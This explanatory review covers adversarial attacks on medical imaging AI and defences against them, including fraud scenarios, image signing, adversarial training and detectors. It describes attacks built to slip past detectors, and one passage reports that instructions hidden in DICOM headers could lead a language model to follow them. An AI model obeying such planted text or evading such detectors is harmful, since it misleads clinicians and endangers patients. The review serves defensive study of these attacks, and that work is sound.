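They also ran decoy servers for 324 days. Most visitors who sent a test message never retrieved images. Yaben and colleagues suspect that skilled attackers recognised the decoys and left, but many visitors may just have been cataloguing the internet. *DICOMHawk* (2026) describes a more convincing decoy, which automatically loads public scans from The Cancer Imaging Archive and adds invented patient details.

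### Guidelines for radiology departments

*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) sets out joint guidelines endorsed by the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The guidelines were presented at SIIM's 2026 annual meeting. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, they replace a 2019 document and recommend that hospitals use firewalls, virtual private networks, encryption and backups, install updates promptly, train staff regularly, close unused ports and allow only approved programs to run.

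These are general security measures, but several would make an attack on imaging AI harder. A firewall that admits only known clinical systems would take an exposed server off the open internet. Backups would let a hospital compare a suspicious scan with an earlier copy.

Images can also reach hospitals offline, on discs and USB drives. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that at the SIIM meeting, the neuroradiologist Reza Forghani warned hospitals not to load these directly into their systems. He was mainly concerned about stolen data and malicious software, but an altered scan could arrive the same way.

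These measures do little to stop a dermatologist from altering a photograph before sending it, because the dermatologist is an authorised user and the file arrives through the proper channel.

### Three fraud scenarios

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that money would be the main motive for such attacks. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011, and they describe how adversarial images could be used to commit fraud in billing, drug trials and insurance. All three scenarios are hypothetical, and each assumes that someone with money at stake accepts an algorithm's reading.

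The billing scenario concerns US dermatologists, who earn a fee for each procedure. One in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer trying to prevent such fraud by having an AI system confirm from a photograph that surgery is needed. A dishonest dermatologist could then add a faint pattern to the photograph that makes the system classify the lesion as malignant. If the dermatologist chose only borderline lesions, even an expert reviewer would struggle to show that the classification was wrong.

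Insurers have only partly moved towards requiring an automated reading before they pay for surgery. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays for automated readings of retinal photographs, but that is not the same as requiring them. Simpler fraud also works well. The Florida dermatologist did not need to alter any images, and some doctors already bill at the highest permitted rate more than 90% of the time.

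Even if an insurer did check photographs, the dermatologist would have easier tricks than an adversarial attack. They could photograph the same mole ten times and send the picture that the software rates as most suspicious, or send a picture of someone else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues think the insurer could catch a substituted picture, because skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are often as individual as fingerprints. It could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones and with everyone else's claims. Copying a picture from a public archive would be riskier still, since the insurer can download the same archive. An image with an adversarial pattern passes these checks because it still shows the right patient, so the attack has an advantage over the easier tricks only once an insurer has automated its decisions and started looking for reused images.

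In the drug-trial scenario, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires an AI system to measure tumours on patients' scans, and the company running the trial alters the scans so that its drug seems to work. Approval could be very lucrative. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion four years after approval.

In 2025, the European Medicines Agency accepted evidence from AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a fatty liver disease, provided that a pathologist verifies the result. This check is a real obstacle to an attack that adds a faint pattern to the image to change the AI's score. The tissue would still look the same to the pathologist, so the false score would seem wrong.

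If a company altered every scan in the same way in a trial that compares its drug with a placebo, both groups would appear to improve equally. To make the drug look effective, the company would also need to know which patients had received it, and blinded trials are designed to hide that. The attack would be easier in a trial without a comparison group. Altering scans might be harder to detect than cruder fraud, such as inventing patients, which an auditor could discover from hospital records. But the hospitals that took the scans would still have the originals.

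An insurer would have the opposite motive. If it had to pay for eye surgery whenever an AI system confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it could add patterns to mildly abnormal images so that the system confirmed fewer cases. This seems the least likely of the three scenarios, because an insurer can already save money by disputing or delaying claims, and the doctor who took the photograph could produce the original in court.

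Finlayson and colleagues also describe an ophthalmologist who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens to make every patient appear diseased. This attack wouldn't require altering any files, but the patch would be visible in every photograph, so it would work only if nobody looked at the photographs.

### How closely do products resemble the laboratory models?

The FDA cleared 1,430 AI devices between 1995 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Of these, 1,094 were for radiology and only 9 for pathology. Laboratory attacks cover a different mix of tasks, partly because researchers choose tasks that have public data. Finlayson and colleagues, for example, chose retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions in part because the images were available.

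*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 radiology systems with the CE mark, which allows their sale in the EU. Only four read chest X-rays. The others analysed mammograms, CT scans, ultrasound or MRI of the prostate. Even the chest products can differ a lot from the laboratory models. One of them, Annalise Enterprise CXR, looks for 124 findings, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' chest classifier looked only for pneumothorax.

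Fehr and colleagues searched vendors' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for public information on the 14 products. They asked 55 questions about each product and gave one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%. The table shows how many vendors had published at least part of the information an attacker would want in order to build a surrogate.

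| Information | Products out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Summary of the machine-learning method | 7 |
| Where the training data came from geographically | 5 |
| When the training data were collected | 3 |
| Which machines produced the images | 2 |

The researchers spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, and one person did all the scoring, so they may have missed some information. The products also date from January 2023 or earlier. Still, an outsider would have had to guess the training data for most of these products.

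US records are not much more complete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023. The records include the supporting study's sample size for only 46.7% of the devices, and its participants' demographic characteristics for 4.5%. These figures describe the evidence behind the clearance, not the training data.

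Nobody seems to know how many products were trained on public datasets. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* describes three medical AI tools. The developers of one combined a public dataset with data from a broker, and those of another, which reads chest X-rays, used an open dataset. Three tools are far too few to estimate the share across the market, but they show that an attacker could have the same training data as a working tool.

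Products may also have features that laboratory models lack, such as rejecting poor images, combining several models or returning a category instead of a probability, and any of these could stop an attack. But hospitals are slow to replace software, so an attack that did work on a product might keep working for years. Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most US hospitals still used a system of disease codes from 1978, although a revision had been available since 1990.

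A convincing test would send altered images to a cleared device through its normal input and record what the clinic sees. The experiments of Ghosh and colleagues partly meet this standard, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are commercial products whose weights the researchers did not have. But both are general-purpose models, so the results are weak evidence about a specialised device for reading mammograms.

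### Would a criminal bother with gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research on adversarial examples has drifted away from what attackers do in practice. Attackers usually try simple tricks and keep whatever works. They rarely need a surrogate model or an optimised pattern.

Past attacks on hospitals fit this view. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* describes the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, which required no knowledge of radiology or neural networks. The attack began when someone clicked on an email, and eight weeks later ransomware spread across all 54 acute hospitals.

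Newer AI systems may also be vulnerable to simple attacks that use text. Speakers at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology warned that an attacker could hide written instructions in a DICOM header, the text that accompanies each image. A language model that reads the header might follow them. Writing a sentence takes much less skill than designing an adversarial pattern, but the attack would not work on a classifier that receives only the pixels.

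Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, described another possibility at the congress. An attacker could tell a hospital that some of its scans are false and demand payment for a list of them. The attacker would not have to design the false scans to mislead a particular model. A hospital that could not verify its archive might have to take the threat seriously even if the attacker had altered only a handful of scans as proof.

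One reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that attacks are becoming easier to carry out. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks AI systems can complete on their own was doubling within months. If that makes hospital systems easier to break into, more outsiders will be able to reach the images.

However, easier intrusion helps every kind of attacker, especially those whose crimes are already profitable. An intruder who gets into a PACS can still choose between ransomware, which brings in money directly, and an adversarial pattern, which brings in money only through some further scheme. Easier intrusion is therefore a strong reason for hospitals to protect their networks, but a weaker reason to expect gradient-based attacks in particular.

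### The incident record

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in the healthcare sector in 2025, according to Healthcare in Europe. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs SIIM's security committee and led the work on the guidelines, said in 2026 that there are no published data on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. He also said that such attacks have "increased exponentially since 2000", which is hard to establish without data.

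Published work on adversarial attacks against medical AI relies on experiments and hypothetical cases, such as the fraud examples of Finlayson and colleagues and the poisoning scenarios of Abtahi and colleagues. Neither paper describes a confirmed attack on an imaging system in clinical use.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, because an adversarial image looks normal and the resulting misdiagnosis looks like any other mistake by the software. Ransomware attacks are easier to notice because the criminals reveal them to demand payment. To confirm an adversarial attack, an investigator would need the original image, the altered copy and the version of the software that read it.

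The official reporting system is poorly suited to detecting these attacks. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* analysed all 1,841 reports of problems with FDA-listed AI devices up to July 2025. The reports averaged about 120 words, and one had only four. A short note that the software missed a nodule would not show whether someone had tampered with the scan.

Suppose, for illustration, that investigators recognise and publish 1% of attacks, independently of one another. The probability of having no confirmed case would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, after 10 attacks, and 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, after 300. At that rate, the absence of confirmed cases would be good evidence that there had not been hundreds of attacks, but almost no evidence that there had not been ten. Nobody knows the real rate, and it may be lower than 1%.

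### Hashing and signing images

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a scanner or camera should compute a hash of every image as soon as it takes it. A hash works like the checksums that protect public datasets and has the same weakness, since an intruder who can replace the image may be able to replace the stored code as well. A digital signature solves this problem:

$$h = H(x), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(h)$$

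The function H turns the image file x into the hash h. The scanner uses a secret key k to turn h into the signature s, which it stores with the image. The AI software has a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If someone alters even one pixel, h changes and s no longer matches it, and an attacker without k cannot create a valid signature for the altered image.

This would stop an outsider who alters scans in the network or the PACS, provided that the scanner's key stays secret. It also protects against forged tumours, which adversarial training does not. Encrypted connections are a weaker safeguard because they protect an image only in transit. Once the image is in the archive, someone with the right permissions can still change it.

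AI software usually shrinks or rescales an image before analysing it, which alters the hash. The software must therefore verify the original file first and then convert it itself. If another program converts the image beforehand, the signature check will fail even though nobody has tampered with the image.

A signature also cannot show whether someone tampered with the scene in front of the camera. As Finlayson and colleagues point out, a patch on the lens becomes part of the image before the camera computes the hash. A dermatologist could also use a signing camera to photograph an altered image on a screen. The faint pattern might be lost in the new photograph, but the signature would be valid either way. Insurers could require images to go straight from the camera to an independent company for analysis, which would stop a clinic from altering the files but not from putting a patch on the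 lens.

Cost is another limit. Every scanner would need a key, and every vendor would have to support the same scheme. Finlayson and colleagues call standardisation across the health system an immense challenge. Checking an image's origin also takes time, which matters when a patient may be having a stroke. Hospitals would need a rule for urgent scans that fail the check, and the obvious one is to have a doctor read them without the AI.

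### Review by a clinician

Because a faint pattern leaves the disease visible, a radiologist who reads the whole image can still find it. Even a radiologist who mistakes the attack for an ordinary software error protects the patient by overruling the software, although the attack then goes unrecorded. The EU database entry for SenseCare Chest DR Pro, one of the products in Fehr and colleagues' study, includes this safeguard in its warning that the product cannot be used alone and that a qualified professional should make the final diagnosis.

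The protection is weaker when the software decides which images a doctor examines closely. Two of the other products identify normal chest X-rays or mammograms. If a hospital lets such a product remove normal cases from the radiologists' workload, a pattern that hides a tumour from the software might also keep a radiologist from seeing the image. A product that only reorders the queue carries less risk because a radiologist still reads every scan, but an urgent case could wait longer.

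Human review also fails when a forgery is convincing enough to mislead radiologists as well as the AI, and it helps little in the borderline cases that a fraudster would choose. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* that radiologists may not know about AI-specific security risks or be trained in them. Speakers at the European congress worried that, over time, staff who leave more of the reading to AI will get less practice and may lose the ability to notice its mistakes.

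## Does open data help defenders build and test stronger models?

Signatures and human review protect a model without changing it. Developers can also try to make the model itself harder to mislead, which requires medical images. Many attackers need such images too.

### Training on adversarial examples

The usual method is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model throughout its training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

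$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each image x with label y, the inner part finds the pattern δ within the budget ε that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to lower the average of this worst-case loss over the images D.

In practice, developers search for the worst pattern with projected gradient descent. Because the network's weights change during training, earlier patterns become outdated and developers have to generate new ones at every stage. Ten steps of projected gradient descent add ten gradient computations each time the network trains on an image.

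If this works, the model gives the same answer for a training image and every permitted variation of it. It may still fail on images of new patients, and whether it does depends partly on the amount of training data.

### Why resistance takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. Images have d pixels and belong to one of two classes, such as diseased (y = 1) and healthy (y = −1):

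$$x = y\mu + \sigma z$$

Here μ is the pattern that distinguishes the classes, with a typical size of 1 at each pixel. The noise z is random and independent at every pixel, and its strength σ can be as large as a small constant times the fourth root of d. In a large image, the noise at any one pixel can therefore be much stronger than the pattern.

A learner can classify new images almost perfectly after training on one labelled example. It uses the example as the weights of a linear model, and the signal adds up over all the pixels while the noise mostly cancels.

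An attacker can exploit the noise that remains in those weights. Suppose the learner averages n examples, which leaves noise of about σ/√n in each weight. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by about ε·d·σ/√n, leaving out constants, while the signal contributes about d. For small budgets, the attack therefore fails once

$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

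Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can succeed with far fewer examples. For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of pixels, which is 512 for a 512 × 512 image. Ignoring constants, a task that needs one example for ordinary accuracy could need hundreds for accuracy under attack.

This does not mean that a hospital needs 512 X-rays, because neighbouring pixels in real scans are related and one disease can take many forms. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed images whose pixels are only black or white, and found that a model needs no extra data if it first rounds each pixel back to black or white. The amount of extra data needed therefore depends on the kind of image and model.

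The extra images may not need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary model on labelled images, used it to label a much larger unlabelled set, and used both sets for adversarial training. With 500,000 extra photographs, they beat the previous best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by more than five percentage points. Dong and colleagues describe a similar method that Li and colleagues developed for medical images. This approach could suit medicine because paying specialists to label scans is expensive, although the final model may learn the first one's labelling mistakes.

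This theory also applies to private data. A company with a million scans in a private archive gets the same benefit from them, so open data is most useful to universities and small firms without such an archive.

### Adversarial training on medical images

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) compared small and large public collections in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. Adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on unaltered images in the two small collections, which held 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 patches from lung CT scans. The loss was smaller on the large collection, 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert.

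The researchers then changed the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals using the average and spread of the images passing through. Adversarial images have a different average and spread from ordinary ones, so the researchers gave each type its own set of these layers. With this change, the network's AUC did not differ significantly from that of a standard model.

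Han and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate loss on CheXpert, because the test set had only 202 scans and they counted a difference as significant only if P was below 0.001. They also tested the models on 22,433 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the new model came close to the standard one but was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

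The two sets of layers also create a practical problem, because a clinic would have to choose one for each image without knowing which images someone had altered. Han and colleagues credit one set with preserving accuracy and the other with resisting attacks, so choosing the safer set would bring back some of the accuracy loss.

In these experiments, the AUC of the two-set model rose for most conditions as the training data grew from 1% to 10% to all of the CheXpert images. Pneumonia was an exception, and adversarially trained models were less accurate and less stable on it than standard ones. Only 2.4% of the collection shows pneumonia, so even a huge dataset can have relatively few examples of a particular disease.

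Dong and colleagues ran their own benchmark on three public collections. The table shows results before and after adversarial training, both on unaltered images and under white-box projected gradient descent attacks. The attack budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Training images | Measure | Unaltered | Attack, ε = 1/255 | Attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messidor (retina) | 960 | Accuracy | 71.3% → 58.8% | 21.3% → 57.5% | 0.0% → 43.3% |
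| ISIC 2017 (skin) | 2,000 | Accuracy | 64.9% → 61.2% | 38.4% → 57.9% | 12.8% → 35.1% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 8,000 | AUC | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.23 → 0.67 | 0.12 → 0.36 |

The trained models kept most of their performance against the smaller budget, but all three did worse than a coin toss against the larger one. MedFocusLeak, the attack on vision-language models, used twice the larger budget.

Making the retinal model resistant to attack lowered its ordinary accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, or about one additional error for every eight patients. Across the three tasks, the loss was smaller where the training set was larger. This fits the theory, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that it could be a coincidence. The chest model was also rather inaccurate to begin with, so it had less accuracy to lose.

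Joel, Umrao and colleagues at Yale tested adversarial training on cancer images in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021). They trained one model on 2,600 lung nodules from public CT scans, another on 1,696 lesions from public mammograms, and a third on 4,000 brain lesions from one institution's own MRI registry. They attacked all three with a budget of 0.002, apparently also on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a very faint attack, about half of one step in an 8-bit image.

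| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Under attack, standard training | Under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 75.4% | 26.9% | 67.7% |
| Mammograms | 76.4% | 27.7% | 63.4% |
| Brain MRI | 93.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |

These figures give gains of 40.8 points for CT and 62.9 for MRI, although Joel and colleagues report 42.9 and 73.2. Either way, the model trained on private images gained the most, so a defender with a good archive does not depend on public collections.

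Even this faint attack still lowered each model's performance by 6 to 13 points. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a more recent review, likewise concludes that adversarial training rarely restores the original performance. The attack results it cites match the Yale team's, so it adds little new evidence on this point.

### Detecting altered images

A developer can leave the model unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious images for a person to check. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues trained detectors for the three tasks that Finlayson and colleagues had attacked, using images from the same public sources.

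One of their detectors measures how closely an image resembles the training images of the class that the model has assigned it to:

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x'\in X_k}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

X_k is the set of training images in class k, z(x) is the network's internal representation of image x, and σ now sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. An altered image that the model classifies as healthy tends to have an internal representation unlike those of real healthy images, so its score is low.

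This detector had an AUC above 0.99 against four kinds of attack on all three tasks. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random altered image than to a random unaltered one. A simpler detector, which used the network's internal features directly, had an AUC above 0.98. Another, based on distances to an image's nearest neighbours, was less reliable, and its AUC fell to 0.65 for single-step attacks on skin images.

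Ma and colleagues explain that a medical network normally responds to a small area around the lesion, and an attack shifts its attention to irrelevant parts of the image. When everyday photographs are attacked, attention usually stays on the object, so the disturbance stands out less.

They also report that detectors trained on one kind of attack recognised the others perfectly. But in that experiment they trained and tested the detectors on the same underlying images, so the detectors had already seen other altered versions of each test image. Results on images from new patients would be more convincing.

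Even an excellent detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is altered, and a detector catches 99% of altered images but also flags 1% of normal ones. Out of a million images, it would flag 99 altered ones and about 10,000 normal ones. Staff who found nothing wrong in 99 of every 100 alarms would probably start to ignore them.

A more serious objection is that the attacks in this study took no account of the detector. An attacker who knows about it can include it in the calculation:

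$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, g(x+\delta)$$

The function g is the detector's score for how suspicious an image is, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The attacker looks for a pattern that misleads the classifier while keeping g low. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used this approach on handwritten digits and everyday photographs to defeat ten detectors, including one based on kernel density, the measure in the formula above. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2021) did the same to detectors for medical images by keeping the network's internal representation of an altered image close to those of normal images.

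Ma and colleagues themselves expected that better attacks might fool both the model and the detector. Open data could also help attackers develop these attacks. If a vendor trained its detector on a public collection, an attacker could train a similar one and practise against it.

In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models for Cancer Imaging*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on the Yale team's three kinds of cancer image. At a budget of 0.004, the best detector told altered images from unaltered ones 100% of the time for CT and mammograms, and 90% for MRI. It did worse on fainter patterns. The researchers consider this less worrying because fainter patterns do less damage, but their earlier results only partly support this. Halving the budget from 0.004 to 0.002 made the attack on MRI much weaker but hardly changed its effect on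 CT scans or mammograms.

They also compared detection with adversarial training on an equal mix of unaltered and altered images.

| Defence | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detection | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The rows are not quite comparable because the researchers excluded altered images from the score when the detector caught them, while the adversarially trained model had to classify every image. This makes detection look better than it would in a clinic where nobody is free to read the rejected scans.

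### Independent tests of robustness

Outsiders can use open data to test models as well as train them. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018) proposed adversarial examples as a benchmark for medical models, on the grounds that creating them costs much less than collecting and labelling a new, varied set of test images.

Such tests can also expose weaknesses unrelated to attacks. Joel and colleagues measured the smallest change to each image that would alter the model's answer, then set aside the most sensitive fifth of the images. Without them, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI, from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT and from 76.4% to 80.1% for mammograms. For MRI, the sensitive fifth contained about 85% of the model's mistakes on unaltered images. A hospital could send such images to a radiologist first, though selecting the images on which the model is least confident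 might work as well.

It is less clear whether a test can rank models fairly. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, reviewed 16 earlier papers on attacks against chest X-ray models. Each paper used a single dataset, nine used a single architecture, and only two tested strong defences.

The University of Luxembourg team then used images from three public collections to attack seven models that check X-rays for up to 18 diseases. They scored each model by how often the disease it rated most probable under attack matched the correct label. Because one X-ray can show several diseases, they also compared the model's top three with the correct labels. The table gives the scores for four of the models, which share an architecture, when the attacker had the weights of the model under attack.

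| Model's training images | Top disease, NIH images | Top disease, CheXpert images | Top disease, PadChest images | Top three, NIH images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 34.4% | 3.3% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 34.9% |
| All three | 4.8% | 5.6% | 8.6% | 32.1% |

Of these four models, the NIH model ranks first on NIH images when judged by its top disease, but third when judged by its top three. Its score on PadChest images is a tenth of that on CheXpert images. Changing the architecture also changed the order, since a DenseNet did better than a ResNet on NIH images but worse on PadChest images. A vendor could advertise a good result for almost any of these models by choosing the right test.

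Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing datasets makes models less robust, which would count against combining public collections for defence. However, their result depends on the measure and on the test images. Measured by the top three diseases, the model trained on all three collections did much better than the NIH model on NIH and PadChest images, but much worse on CheXpert images (19.1% against 43.0%). None of the models compared were adversarially trained, so the result also does not contradict the theory of Schmidt and colleagues.

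There is also reason to doubt the scores. The NIH model scored 13.8% when attacked with its own weights and almost the same, 15.7% to 15.8%, when attacked through any of the other models. The model trained on all three collections did better against an attack with its own weights than against the others. Many of the errors may have been there before any attack. Scores for unaltered images would settle the question, but the tables don't include them.

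The Luxembourg team also asked which mistakes would be most harmful. Confusing two diseases with the same treatment matters less than confusing two with different treatments. As a rough guide, they counted how often each pair of diseases appears together in the NIH labels, then designed attacks that push a model towards unlikely combinations. These attacks cut the NIH model's score from 13.8% to about 3%. An outsider could not have built this test without access to a large set of labels.

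Running these attacks required the models' weights as well as the images. The weights were also public, many of them in a free library called TorchXRayVision. Open data can also make tests less reliable, because a developer may have trained a model on the same images that the tester uses. Test sets that stay private, like ISIC's, avoid this problem.

### Checking the labels

Outsiders can find faults in public data without running a model. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, examined about 700 images from two public collections for *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2019). One was ChestX-ray14, whose creators had used software to extract the labels from radiologists' reports.

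"Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets" describes a radiologist's check of the labels in two public X-ray collections. In ChestX-ray14, the labels often did not match what she saw in the images. Labels marking a disease as present were correct less often than stated in the documentation, mostly by 10 to 30 percentage points. Labels in MURA, which contains X-rays of arms and hands, were more accurate but unreliable for worn joints. She did not have the patients' records, so some of the disagreements may not be errors in the labels.

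She also found that many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" showed patients who already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A model could score well by learning to recognise the tube, then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Finlayson et al. and Ma et al. both trained their chest models on these labels.

Adversarial training does not correct labelling errors and could entrench them, because it trains a model to keep predicting the given label when an image is perturbed, even if that label is wrong. Defenders therefore benefit when someone checks the labels before training, and if the dataset is public, people outside the organisation that made it can do so.

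### Do the gains reach products?

Han, Joel, Ma, Dong, Ghamizi and their colleagues worked with research models, not commercial products. Their results show that defenders can use open data to make some models more resistant to adversarial attacks, but they do not show that any patient has benefited. Vendors disclose so little about how they train their products that outsiders usually cannot tell whether they use adversarial training.

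Vendors have reasons not to make their models more resistant to attack. A loss of ordinary accuracy would affect every patient and be visible in every comparison with a competitor, while the benefit would appear only during an attack, and none has been confirmed. A vendor might accept a loss of one point for that protection, but probably not the 12.5 points that the Messidor model lost. Licences can also be an obstacle, since some images in the ISIC Archive are closed to commercial use.

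Label audits are probably easier to apply to products than robustness tests, because any company that trains on a public dataset can correct the labels at little cost and gain accuracy. Ghamizi and colleagues urge researchers to try their methods on actual use cases, but testing a closed product requires a licence or the vendor's cooperation, and a public dataset provides neither.

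## Should developers and data holders publish less?

When developers publish more about a medical model, they make it easier for outsiders to check and for attackers to imitate. Bortsova and colleagues measured how much imitation helps an attacker, and advise the developers of some products to publish less. Other researchers think such secrecy offers little protection and that closing datasets would harm patients.

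### The case for withholding details

Bortsova and colleagues limit their advice to products meant for clinical use. It applies mainly where users have a reason to manipulate the result and could alter an image without anyone noticing. A dermatologist who needs an insurer's approval before operating meets both conditions. A salaried radiologist who uses software for a second opinion could alter an image unnoticed but has no obvious reason to do so.

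For products at risk, Bortsova and colleagues first recommend defences such as adversarial training and detectors. Because none of these is fully reliable, they also recommend making it harder to train a good surrogate. They say developers should withhold the architecture, the starting weights, the names of any public datasets they used, and details of the patients, scanners and imaging protocols in the training data. Developers should also consider using custom architectures, random starting weights and more private images. The recommendation is to use these measures alongside other defences, and only where they do not significantly reduce performance or slow development.

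They would still have the developer publish how it evaluated the product, including a description of the test data, because keeping this secret would make it harder to ensure that the product is safe. But a company that tests its own closed product against attacks would not have to publish which attacks it tried or the settings it used.

The advice to keep training images and model architecture secret follows from the finding that attacks usually did less damage when the attacker's surrogate model differed from the target in either respect. Secrecy can help even if it doesn't stop every attacker. For example, a dishonest clinic may choose a simpler fraud if building a working surrogate would take months.

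Hiding a dataset's name costs no accuracy, but giving up pre-training can cost a lot. In the larger retinal experiment, the AUC on unaltered images was 0.94 with ImageNet weights and 0.86 without them. The pre-trained model therefore put a healthy image above a diseased one in 6 of every 100 pairs, and the other model did so in 14. Under attack by a surrogate with the same training images and architecture, the pre-trained model got all 100 pairs wrong and the other got 56 wrong. If q is the share of pairs that an attacker has altered, the two models make equally many errors when

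$$6(1-q) + 100q = 14(1-q) + 56q$$

This gives q = 8/52, or about 15%. On these figures, dropping pre-training would reduce the number of errors only if attackers altered more than that share of the images. The calculation counts every error equally, but errors that a fraudster chooses may do more harm than ordinary ones. Even so, 15% is a very high threshold for a type of attack with no confirmed clinical case.

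For pathology, following the advice to give up pre-training would have made the networks more vulnerable, because the attack did more damage to those that had started from random weights. Pre-training made no difference to the AUC on unaltered images. Before giving up pre-training, a developer would have to test whether it makes a particular product more vulnerable.

### Testing against an attacker who knows everything

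In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short secret that its users can change, has to stay hidden. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and they call relying on a hidden design "security through obscurity".

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They were responding to the fact that other researchers had quickly broken most published defences. Inventors had often tested their defences only with standard attacks built to beat older ones. Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows the model, its weights and its defence, and to design new attacks against that defence.

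There is a logical reason to prefer this test:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_s, y) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here δₛ is a pattern within the budget ε that an attacker designed on a surrogate model. It can't raise the target's loss L by more than the worst permitted pattern does, so a target that withstands every permitted pattern also withstands those from attackers who know less about it. Withstanding patterns designed on one surrogate proves much less, since the next attacker may have a better surrogate.

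Some defences distort a model's gradients so that the usual gradient-based attacks fail, but they don't remove the patterns that fool the model. An attacker can still find those patterns by querying the model or using a different loss function. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) repeats the warning that a defence that works only against black-box attackers may rely on obscurity.

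Carlini and colleagues advise on testing, not on what a company should publish. A developer could test a model against a fully informed attacker and still withhold the names of its datasets. Bortsova and colleagues accept such tests for finding the worst case, and add tests with less informed attackers to estimate the risk in practice.

They disagree more about how much it matters that a model withstands a poorly informed attacker. Even adversarially trained medical models can fail badly against an attacker who has their weights, so withholding the weights has some value. But a vendor whose product survives a few attacks developed on surrogate models may wrongly conclude that it is robust and stop looking for better attacks.

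### Do secret training data work like a key?

Carlini and colleagues allow defenders to keep a small amount of information secret if they can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract it. As an example of a poor secret, they describe a developer who adds the same random numbers to every output. An attacker can work out these numbers by comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones.

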